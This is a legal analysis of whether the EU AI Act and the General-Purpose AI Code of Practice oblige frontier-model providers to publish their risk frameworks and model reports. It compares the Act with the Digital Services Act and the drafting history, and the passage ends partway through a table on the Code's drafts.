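# Does the EU AI Act Require AI Companies to Publish Their Risk Management Documents?

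## The documents, the law and who must prepare them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. One part of it requires the companies behind the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the large-scale dangers those models pose. Companies that follow the code of practice written under the Act record this work in two documents. A Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages such dangers in general, and a Safety and Security Model Report covers one model. The company sends both to the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

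Suppose a company finishes a frontier model, documents its dangers and the safeguards against them, and sends the file to Brussels. A lawyer who says the company must also publish the file could mean that the Act requires it, which would apply to every company in the Act's scope. The lawyer could also mean that the company promised to publish when it signed the code, which would apply only to companies that made that promise. A weaker claim is that the Act permits publication, and perhaps favours it, but leaves the decision to the company. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

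### Which models the duties cover

The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which Article 3(63) defines as models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The definition sets no threshold for generality, so the Commission has supplied a working test. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), a copy of a Commission press release, gives the test as more than 10^23 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) in training, plus the ability to generate language. The "provider" is the company or body that develops or commissions the model and places it on the EU market under its own name.

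The relevant duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

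Under Article 51, a model can acquire this status through its capabilities or through a Commission decision. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure in the working test above. The European Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), describes the threshold as capturing the most advanced models of the day, a group that may change over time. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, which prints the Act's articles beside their explanatory recitals, gives examples of the criteria: the size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. A provider whose model meets the capability condition must notify the Commission.

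Few companies are in this position for now. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement reproduced with the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025). They also warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

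The supervisor is the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Under Article 3(47), references to the AI Office are read as references to the Commission, so the two are legally the same. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. A provider therefore files its risk documents with one regulator rather than twenty-seven national ones.

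### A binding Act and a voluntary Code

A regulation is the strongest form of EU legislation. It applies directly in every member state, with no need for a national law to carry it out. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* lists what providers of models with systemic risk must do:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
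- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Neither a Framework nor a Model Report appears in that list, or anywhere else in the Act. Both come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 ("the Code"), which independent experts drafted under Article 56 of the Act. The Act therefore has no specific rule on publishing them. It imposes duties to assess, mitigate and document, and following the Code is one way for a provider to show that it has met them.

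The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code as a voluntary tool and lists its signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the Framework and the Model Report. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance. A provider that does not sign must instead show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. It will still need a written account of its risk work, but it does not have to produce documents with the Code's titles or contents.

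Signing the Code benefits providers, but its statement of objectives states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Meeting a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request, would give a provider more protection through a legal presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models, a gap the Code fills in the meantime.

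Commission guidelines are a third layer. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates the guidelines for model providers to 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code. They explain how the Commission interprets terms such as "general-purpose AI model" and "provider", which is useful to know because the Commission also enforces the rules. The guidelines cannot add duties to the Act, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means.

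### What the two documents contain

A Framework is a company's standing policy. Measure 1.1 of the Code calls for a high-level description of how the signatory assesses and mitigates systemic risks now and how it plans to do so in future. The Framework's core is a set of systemic risk tiers, or levels of danger. The company must define these by what a model can do, in measurable terms, and include at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. In a hypothetical set of tiers for biological weapons, one might begin where a model gives a novice substantial help, and a higher one where it gives an expert new ideas.

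The Framework must explain how the company uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and what safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. Other parts cover who in the company is responsible for which risk, when lighter tests take place during development, and whether outside bodies such as governments influence the decision to release. Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of approving it internally.

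A Model Report applies all this to a single model, in much finer detail. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set its contents:

| Part of the Model Report | What the signatory must include |
|---|---|
| Description (7.1) | Architecture, capabilities, training method and data, expected uses, the versions on offer, and the principles the model should follow, with its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything) |
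| Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | A detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company took its decision |
| Risks and safeguards (7.3) | All evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, the limits of those safeguards, security measures, and development plans for the next six months |
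| External reports (7.4) | Available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for having used none |
| Wider changes (7.5) | Developments that alter the risk landscape, such as a new training technique, or reasoning traces that humans find harder to read |

Publication is contentious partly because of what the documents contain. An outsider who wants to know whether a company's confidence in its model is justified would look first at the reasons for proceeding and the evaluation results. But the same document also contains security arrangements and unreleased research plans, and it may include sample outputs from tests of weapons knowledge. Few people would want all of that published, so the realistic dispute is over summaries and redacted versions.

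A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model reaches the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may take up to 15 business days longer, provided it sends an interim report at once. Signatories must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Measure 7.7 allows them to provide access through "a publicly accessible link" or a secure channel, so they may deliver the report by publishing it or by sharing it confidentially.

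### Who receives what

The *EU AI Act* requires providers of general-purpose models to make different information available to regulators, companies that build products on the models, and the public. Article 53(1)(a) obliges providers to keep technical documentation up to date so that they can supply it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Companies that build on a model are also entitled to information, because a company building a recruitment tool on a language model, for example, needs to know what the model can and cannot do. The public receives much less, mainly a summary of the content used for training.

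The Code's transparency chapter follows the same division. Its documentation form marks each item as intended for downstream companies, the AI Office or national authorities, and has no marking for the public. Signatories give downstream companies the items intended for them, and normally answer requests for further necessary information within 14 days. The AI Office and national authorities receive their items only if they make a request that states its legal basis and purpose. The chapter only encourages signatories to consider whether they can disclose some of the information to the public.

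Frameworks and Model Reports are also documents for the regulator, but signatories send them without waiting for a request. Publication is covered only by Measure 10.2, under which signatories commit to publish summarised versions "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

### How EU courts read a regulation

Since the Act does not mention the two documents, any duty to publish them must come from interpretation. EU courts interpret a provision by looking at its wording, context and purpose. The Court of Justice said roughly this in *Merck*, a 1983 customs case, and has repeated it ever since. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies the same three methods, which it calls literal, systematic and teleological interpretation, to the Code's rules on internal responsibility. It also draws on general principles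 of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile*. Proportionality requires a measure to be suitable for its aim, necessary for it and not excessively burdensome. *Effet utile* means that a court should prefer a reading that gives a provision practical effect.

A court can use a law's purpose to choose between meanings that its words allow, and EU judges do this more freely than many national judges. Purpose is a much weaker basis for adding an obligation that the words do not contain, especially where a breach can lead to a fine. Article 55 has no verb such as "publish" or "make publicly available", so any argument that it requires publication has to rest on context and purpose.

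A regulation's articles also carry more legal weight than its recitals. The articles lay down the rules, while the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before them, give the legislature's reasons. A court may use a recital to clarify an unclear article, but in *Nilsson* (1998) the Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the provisions. For example, under the Digital Omnibus's new version of Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether codes of practice cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result. Only recital 41 explains that formal approval of codes is no longer necessary because they have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The recital is good evidence of how the legislature sees the Code, but it is not a rule.

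### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties of general-purpose model providers, including those in Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026.

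Under Article 111(3) of the EU AI Act, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This group includes OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Code's drafters named in July 2025 as typical of the most advanced models on the EU market. Successors to these models have had to comply from the day of release. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the dates for general-purpose models or amend Article 55.

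## What the AI Act orders to be published

Chapter V of the Act, which covers general-purpose AI models, requires only two public documents about particular models. Every provider must publish a summary of its model's training content, and the Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk. The chapter's other duties require documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model, or work that the provider does not automatically have to show anyone.

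### Who receives what

| Provision | Duty | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52(1) | The provider notifies the Commission, within two weeks, that a model meets the capability condition | The Commission |
| Article 52(6) | The Commission ensures publication of a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date | The public |
| Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | The provider keeps technical documentation, including evaluation results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
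| Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | The provider supplies information on the model's capabilities, limits and integration | Companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems |
| Article 53(1)(c) | The provider puts a copyright policy in place | None named |
| Article 53(1)(d) | The provider draws up a summary of the training content | The public |
| Article 55(1)(a) | The provider evaluates the model and documents adversarial testing | None named |
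| Article 55(1)(b) | The provider assesses and mitigates systemic risks | None named |
| Article 55(1)(c) | The provider reports serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Article 55(1)(d) | The provider ensures adequate cybersecurity | None named |

The technical documentation has the most in common with the Model Report. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's official online edition, requires it to cover the model's training and testing process and evaluation results. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) sets the minimum contents. For models with systemic risk, Section 2 of the annex adds a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and their results and, where applicable, of adversarial testing and adaptations such as fine-tuning.

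An outsider would need much of this information to check a company's safety claims, but Article 53 gives only the authorities the right to request it. The Code follows the same arrangement. Its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) says that the Section 2 documentation is covered by Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter, which is separate from the publication commitment in Measure 10.2.

The Commission can amend Annexes XI and XII through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, as technology develops. It could use this power to demand more detailed documentation, but not to make the documentation public, because the recipients are listed in Article 53, not in the annexes.

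Companies that build on a model receive less. The European Commission's *Annex 12* includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its input and output formats, and the tools needed to integrate it. It does not list evaluation results, although Article 53 requires enough information for a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A provider with thousands of business customers may find it easiest to put this material on a website, but Article 53 does not require this.

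Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company that releases a frontier model's weights must still prepare the full documentation for the AI Office.

Article 55 specifies a recipient only for incident reports. Its central duty, in Article 55(1)(b), is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. That provision does not require providers to send the assessment to anyone, even the AI Office, so it is hard to read it as requiring publication. The Commission can demand the documentation under Article 91, and signatories of the Code of Practice send theirs without being asked because the Code requires it. Under Article 55(3), the authorities must treat what they obtain as confidential in accordance with Article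 78.

The public list in Article 52(6) contains much less information than any of these documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider that notifies a model may argue that, exceptionally, it presents no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The list names the models classified as presenting systemic risk. It does not have to explain what dangers a model poses or how its provider handles them, and the Commission must respect trade secrets when compiling it. Providers cannot breach the duty to publish the list because it falls on the Commission, which has no deadline.

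The European Union's Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, did not change the wording of Articles 52, 53 and 55 or Annexes XI and XII. In Chapter V, it replaced only Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, shows Article 55 with the same four duties and no publication clause.

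### The argument from contrast

Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to "make publicly available" a summary of training content. Article 55, which is in the same chapter and applies to some of the same providers, contains no such words. A reader may infer that the legislature meant to leave them out, a standard legal inference called reasoning *a contrario*.

The Act's different wording for each audience strengthens this inference. Providers must keep technical documentation to provide to authorities "upon request", make information available to companies that integrate the model, make the training summary publicly available, and report incidents to the AI Office. Drafters who made these distinctions probably did not forget the public when they wrote Article 55. The European Commission seems to read the chapter the same way. The list of duties in its *General-purpose AI obligations under the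 AI Act* uses the word "publish" for the training summary, while the entries for models with systemic risk begin with notifying the Commission, assessing and mitigating risks, and reporting incidents.

The contrast is clearest for incident reports, because Article 55(1)(c) names the recipients and the public is not among them. It is less clear for the risk assessment, because Article 55 names no recipient. The drafters may simply not have addressed disclosure there, as a supporter of publication could argue, but a duty to publish the assessment would then have no basis in the article's text.

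### Publication under the Digital Services Act

The EU legislature wrote a duty to publish risk assessments into an earlier law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065. The Parliament and the Council, which also passed the AI Act, adopted the DSA in October 2022 to govern online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their services, which is close to what Article 55 of the AI Act requires of model providers.

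The DSA then adds the step that the AI Act lacks. Article 42(4) requires the companies to send their reports to the regulators and to make them publicly available within three months of receiving the independent audit report. The European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports* confirms that this is an annual obligation, which begins in the second year after the special rules start to apply to a company. It covers:

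- the results of the risk assessment;
- the mitigation measures;
- the audit report, and the company's report on how it has acted on the audit;
- any consultations with outside experts that supported the work.

Article 42(5) lets a company remove information from the public version if publishing it would disclose confidential information, create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. The company must still give the regulators the complete report and explain what it removed.

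When the Parliament and the Council negotiated the final text of the AI Act in 2023, they had already enacted a clause in the Digital Services Act (DSA) on publishing systemic-risk reports, including a way to handle confidential information. They used the term "systemic risk" again in the AI Act but left out the publication clause. This omission is better evidence of what they thought about publishing risk assessments than the contrast with Article 53(1)(d), because the DSA clause concerns the same kind of document. Article 53(1)(d) covers a summary of training data, which mainly helps copyright holders and others with rights in the data.

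The two laws regulate different things. A platform's report on illegal content or threats to elections will rarely help anyone cause harm, whereas a Model Report may describe how far a model can assist with a biological weapon. The legislature could have left out a publication duty for that reason, which would make the omission deliberate and strengthen the argument from contrast. But redaction could have removed the most dangerous details, so the difference better explains why there is no duty to publish everything than why there is no duty to publish at all.

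CDT's *Civil society statement on meaningful transparency of risk assessments* (2024) argues that publishing risk assessments under the DSA lets researchers, journalists and affected people check that an assessment is more than a "tick box" exercise. A document on the European Ombudsman's website calls publication under Article 42(4) "a central pillar" of the DSA's transparency rules. The results have been uneven, and DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024) raised questions about the timing, completeness and format of the first reports, which came out in late November 2024. The arguments for publication are good grounds for wanting a similar clause in the AI Act, which does not have one.

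The DSA may require some AI companies to publish part of their risk work. The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large platform or search engine. Its recital 32 makes the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing such systems. If the Commission designated a chatbot service as a very large search engine, for instance, the DSA would require the company to publish reports on the service as people use it in the EU. These reports would not replace a Model Report, which covers the model itself.

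### The public register for high-risk systems

The AI Act also has its own publication scheme for a different class of products. Article 49 requires providers of many high-risk AI systems to register them in an EU database. Article 71 makes most of the database public, with a closed section for areas such as policing and migration. Annex VIII requires providers to give their name, the system's intended purpose, and a concise description of the data it uses and how it operates, among other details.

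Even with the register, the provider's full risk file stays with the authorities. The public learns that a system exists and what it is for, but not how the company tested it or which risks remain. The register therefore offers little support for the idea that the Act favours open risk files in general.

One part of the database contains risk findings. Under Article 71, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, deployers (organisations that use an AI system, such as a benefits agency) must enter the data listed in Section C of Annex VIII if they are public authorities or act for them. This data includes a summary of the findings of the deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment, which examines how the system could affect people's rights. The Act therefore requires public bodies that use high-risk systems to publish a summarised risk assessment, but it does not extend this duty to the companies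 that build frontier models.

The 2026 amendments slightly reduced what providers must make public. A provider that concludes its system poses no significant risk, even though it falls within a listed high-risk use, must still register it. Under the 2024 text, the provider also had to enter a short summary of its grounds for that conclusion. The Digital Omnibus deleted this requirement, so the public entry no longer has to include the provider's reasons. Recital 22 of the Omnibus calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but says it is enough for the provider to document the assessment and for national authorities to be able to request it.

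The same amending law does require the AI Office, under the new Article 75d(4), to publish its decisions on non-compliance by the AI systems it supervises and its decisions that make a company's commitments binding. The legislature was clearly considering publication in 2026, yet it added nothing to Article 55. That omission has little significance, because the law's stated aim was to make "targeted amendments" that ease implementation, and a new burden on model providers would not have fit that aim.

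### Parliament's 2023 proposal

The drafting history is the most direct evidence, because the Parliament, one of the two legislative bodies, once proposed almost exactly what advocates of publication want. It adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, by a large majority according to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023). The EU's Official Journal later published the amendments (European Parliament, 2024). They introduced rules for "foundation models", the term then used for what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, the amendments defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

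Article 28b of that position would have required foundation model providers to identify and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to document the risks they could not remove. Providers would also have had to register each model in the same public database as high-risk systems. Under a new Section C of Annex VIII, each entry would have included, besides names and contact details, a description of the model's capabilities and limitations, its foreseeable risks, the measures taken against them, and the risks that remained, with an explanation of why the provider could not mitigate them.

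The negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission ended in December 2023. The registration duty for models did not survive them, but most of the information it covered has a counterpart somewhere in the final Act:

| What Parliament's public entry would have contained | Closest provision in the final Act | Who receives it now |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model and its provider | Article 52(6), the Commission's list, for models with systemic risk only | The public |
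| Sources of training data | Article 53(1)(d), the training summary | The public |
| Computing power and training time | Annex XI, Section 1 | Authorities, on request |
| Benchmark performance and results of internal and external testing | Annex XI, Section 2, for models with systemic risk | Authorities, on request |
| Foreseeable risks, mitigation measures and remaining risks | Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate | No recipient named |

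Section C of Annex VIII still exists, but it is now the part that public authorities fill in when they use high-risk systems.

Article 28b would also have required providers of generative foundation models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of copyright-protected training data. The final Act kept this duty as Article 53(1)(d) and widened it to cover all training content and all general-purpose models, but it dropped the Parliament's proposed duty to publish information about risks. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the drafters meant the Act to require publication of risk information and merely forgot to write it down.

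In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), the Court of Justice accepted that a provision's origins may be relevant to its interpretation. But the drafting history here does not show that the legislature thought publication was a bad idea. The Parliament's proposal was one institution's negotiating position, and the final text does not explain why it was dropped. It would have applied to providers of every foundation model, a far larger group than the handful that now have systemic-risk duties. Negotiators may have dropped registration because it covered too many models, or because the database was designed for finished systems, without ever deciding whether frontier developers in particular should publish their risk work.

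### Whether the matter was left to the Code

Given that gap in the history, the legislature may not have rejected publication but left it for the codes of practice under Article 56 to settle. Some of the politics supports this reading. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed the Parliament's approach to foundation models and called for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. The final Act combined binding duties with a code that fills in the detail. Article 55, for example, imposes a duty to "assess and mitigate" but sets no method, risk thresholds or schedule. On this view, the drafters expected others to settle the question of publication too.

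The reading is plausible, and it weakens any claim that the Act discourages publication. Articles 53 and 55 do not forbid a provider from publishing its own risk assessment, and Article 55(3) binds the authorities that obtain information, not the company that wrote it. The legislature may also have left out a publication requirement because it hoped for publication but preferred that experts work out how much was safe.

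It does much less to establish a legal duty. Even if the legislature left publication to the Code, providers are free not to sign it. Non-signatories must still comply with Article 55, which requires them to assess and mitigate risks. Whether the legislature rejected publication or delegated it to the Code therefore doesn't change whether the Act itself requires it. It does affect whether the Act favours publication and how generously to read what signatories have promised.

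An advocate of mandatory publication needs the stronger claim that in some cases a provider cannot properly mitigate a risk without informing the public. Suppose a provider discovers that criminals can use its model to defeat a common security system, and that the only effective response is to warn the system's operators. A duty to mitigate could then require disclosure, even though Article 55 does not use the word. The argument from contrast does not rule this out, because it concerns a general duty to publish, not what mitigation may require in an emergency. But the example supports only a warning about a specific danger, which is much narrower than routine publication of Frameworks and Model Reports.

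### The training summary as a working publication duty

The only document that every provider must publish is a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content, which under Article 53(1)(d) must follow an AI Office template. Putting such a duty into practice takes considerable work. The Commission released the template on 24 July 2025, after receiving more than 430 responses to a consultation and later comments on the draft from 111 stakeholders. In its published answers on the template, the Commission says that providers must use it, unlike the Code, which is voluntary.

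The template has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model and gives the types and approximate amounts of training data. In the second, it lists its data sources, including public and private datasets, material scraped from the web, user data and synthetic data (data that other AI models generated). For scraped material, it must name its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) and list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. In the third, the provider describes how it processed the data, including how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

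The Commission varied the required level of detail by type of source to protect trade secrets. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that some ambiguities remain, such as whether providers should measure scraped content by file size, tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) or in some other way.

Providers must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market, in a clearly visible place on their website and alongside the model wherever they distribute it. If further training changes the content, the provider must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, and must state and justify any gaps they cannot fill. A provider that fails to publish risks a fine of up to 3% of its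 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 55 contains no such provisions for risk documents. If a court read a publication duty into it, the court would have to decide what the public version should contain, when it was due, how often the provider should update it and what the provider could withhold. For the training summary, the legislature ordered publication and told the AI Office to produce a template. For platform reports, it answered these questions in the DSA. The lack of comparable provisions in Article 55 is further evidence that it does not require providers to publish their risk documents.

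A publication duty also lets outsiders check compliance. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, did so in the days after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Its researchers searched for summaries by hand and graded their transparency and usefulness against the Act and the Commission's explanatory notice. They used a method they had published at an academic conference in June. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that they found 39 summaries and evaluated 38. Most scored a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

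Many of the summaries' faults were basic. The researchers found some summaries almost by accident; OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which of its dated versions. Anthropic and Mistral did better in one respect by publishing separate summaries for models in the same family, whereas Google covered broad families in a single document.

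AIAL also estimated that 20 models lacked a summary they should already have had. This figure is less certain than the others because it depends on which models need their own summary. The Commission lets several models share one when the contents would be identical. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol, and AIAL accepts that Sol might not need its own if it derives from Luna. The two counts don't give a compliance rate, because one counts documents and the other counts models.

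Even so, the researchers could identify missing documents and unanswered questions without seeing the AI Office's files, because Article 53(1)(d) and the template set out what providers must publish. Nobody could do the same for Article 55, because an outsider cannot tell whether a provider that publishes no risk assessment has broken the law.

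## What the Code of Practice asks signatories to publish

Providers that signed the Code of Practice accepted a commitment about publication, which Article 55 does not contain. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out this commitment in Measure 10.2 and makes it conditional. How much a signatory must publish depends mainly on what the condition means.

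### Measure 10.2 clause by clause

Signatories will publish "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". This means a company may not have to publish anything, and if it does, it only has to publish as much as is necessary. It might need to publish its findings on cyberattacks, for instance, but not those on manipulation. The only reasons that count are assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and either is enough. Helping outside researchers find a mistake in a risk assessment would therefore qualify, even if it made nobody safer straight away, but helping customers choose between two models would not.

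If the condition holds, the signatory publishes "a summarised version" of its Framework and Model Reports, and of later updates to them. The Code suggests publishing on the company's website but sets no length, format or deadline. It does set deadlines for giving both documents to the AI Office. A signatory could post its summary months after releasing a model without missing a deadline in the Code, but the delay would be hard to defend if the summary was necessary to mitigate a risk that began on release day.

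The signatory also removes two kinds of material from the summary. The first is detail that would undermine its safety or security measures. For example, a description of how a filter recognises questions about nerve agents would help someone word a question to get past it. The second is "sensitive commercial information", a term the Code does not define. In neither case does the signatory have to weigh secrecy against the public's interest in the information. It also doesn't have to explain its cuts, whereas the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to explain theirs to regulators. However, the AI Office has the full documents and can compare them with the published summary.

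The Code sets a minimum for what signatories publish from their Model Reports, but none for Frameworks. The public version of a Model Report will include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards in place. Under the Code's Glossary, "including" and its grammatical variants introduce a minimum, so a signatory could hardly use the removal clause to omit either element entirely. The minimum does not cover the company's detailed justification for releasing the model, outside evaluators' reports or the plans for the next six months. A reader would therefore learn what the company found and what it did about it, but not necessarily why it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

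The official PDF cites Articles 53(1)(a) and 55(1) of the Act under Commitment 10, which includes Measure 10.2. Article 53(1)(a) concerns technical documentation for the authorities, which matches Measure 10.1 on the records signatories keep for the AI Office. Article 55(1) is therefore the likely basis for publication, and the condition in Measure 10.2 closely follows its wording on assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Commitment 10 does not cite Article 56, the purpose clause in Article 1, or any recital.

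This choice limits the commitment, because signatories have not promised to publish for the sake of general openness. It also suggests that the drafters thought the duty to assess and mitigate risks could sometimes call for publication, though their view does not bind a court.

### The exemption for similarly safe or safer models

Measure 10.2 ends with two exemptions. A signatory need not publish a summary of a Model Report if the model is "similarly safe or safer", and it need not publish a summary of its Framework if all its models are. Appendix 2 of the Code defines the term by comparison with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

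- it reached the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report;
- the signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for the signatory's own models;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its systemic risks unacceptable.

The signatory then compares the new model with the reference model. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score the same or lower on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The new model must also have no known differences, such as in safeguards or architecture, that could foreseeably make it materially more dangerous.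 If information is incomplete, the signatory must allow a wide safety margin.

A model could be no riskier than its reference model for biological weapons but much riskier for cyberattacks. Measure 7.6, which excuses some models from six-monthly updates, addresses this by requiring similarity "for each identified systemic risk". Measure 10.2 doesn't say this, but the sensible reading is that it also requires a comparison for each risk. Otherwise, a company could keep its findings on a new cyber risk private because the model's biological risk had not increased.

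The exemption is sensibly meant to avoid near-identical summaries of models that add no danger. But it applies even if the public has no information about the reference model. A model released in early 2025, before anyone had to write a Model Report, can serve as the reference for a newer one, and the public may then have no summary of either. A model that qualifies by comparison with an older one can also become a reference itself once it has passed the full assessment and the AI Office has its report, and Appendix 2 does not limit how many small steps a company may take in this way.

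The AI Office can check these claims because a signatory that uses the concept must justify doing so in the Model Report. The public can check them only if the signatory chooses to publish the justification.

### Where the Code commits and where it only encourages

The Code's three chapters contain several other provisions on openness, some worded more strongly than others. The transparency and copyright provisions below come from an unofficial online edition by Alexander Zacherl, one of the Code's drafters.

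| Provision | What the public would see | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, Measure 3.5 | Criteria for choosing outside evaluators who want access to the model | Commitment, with an exception for similarly safe models |
| Transparency, Measure 1.2 | Contact details for requesting documentation | Commitment |
| Copyright, Measure 1.3 | Information about the company's web crawlers | Commitment to take appropriate measures |
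| Safety, Measure 10.2 | Summaries of the Framework and Model Reports | Commitment, if necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risks |
| Transparency, Measure 1.2 | The model documentation itself | Encouragement to consider disclosure |
| Copyright, Measure 1.1 | A summary of the copyright policy | Encouragement |
| Safety, Measure 7.7 | The Model Report, if the company delivers it by public link | Option |

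Measure 10.2 is therefore stronger than an encouragement. Signatories "will publish" when the condition holds, whereas under the transparency chapter they are asked only to consider disclosing their documentation.

Measure 7.7 mentions a public link only as an example of how to give the AI Office access, so it is an even weaker basis for publication. The AI Office's copy has to be virtually unredacted, so a company could provide it through a public link only if it was willing to show everyone the same document. Few companies would publish such a version of a report that describes their security arrangements.

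Under Measure 3.5, the public may also learn about a model's dangers from outside researchers, even if the company publishes nothing. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. A signatory cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days, except where disclosure would, for instance, materially increase the systemic risk.

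### How the wording changed between drafts

The experts who wrote the Code first made publication the rule, then made it conditional. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code* dates the first draft to 14 November 2024. Providers complained about having to publish Model Reports under that draft's transparency commitment. The drafters recorded these complaints when they revised the commitment for the second draft, which the European Commission released on 19 December 2024.

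| Draft | Operative words | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
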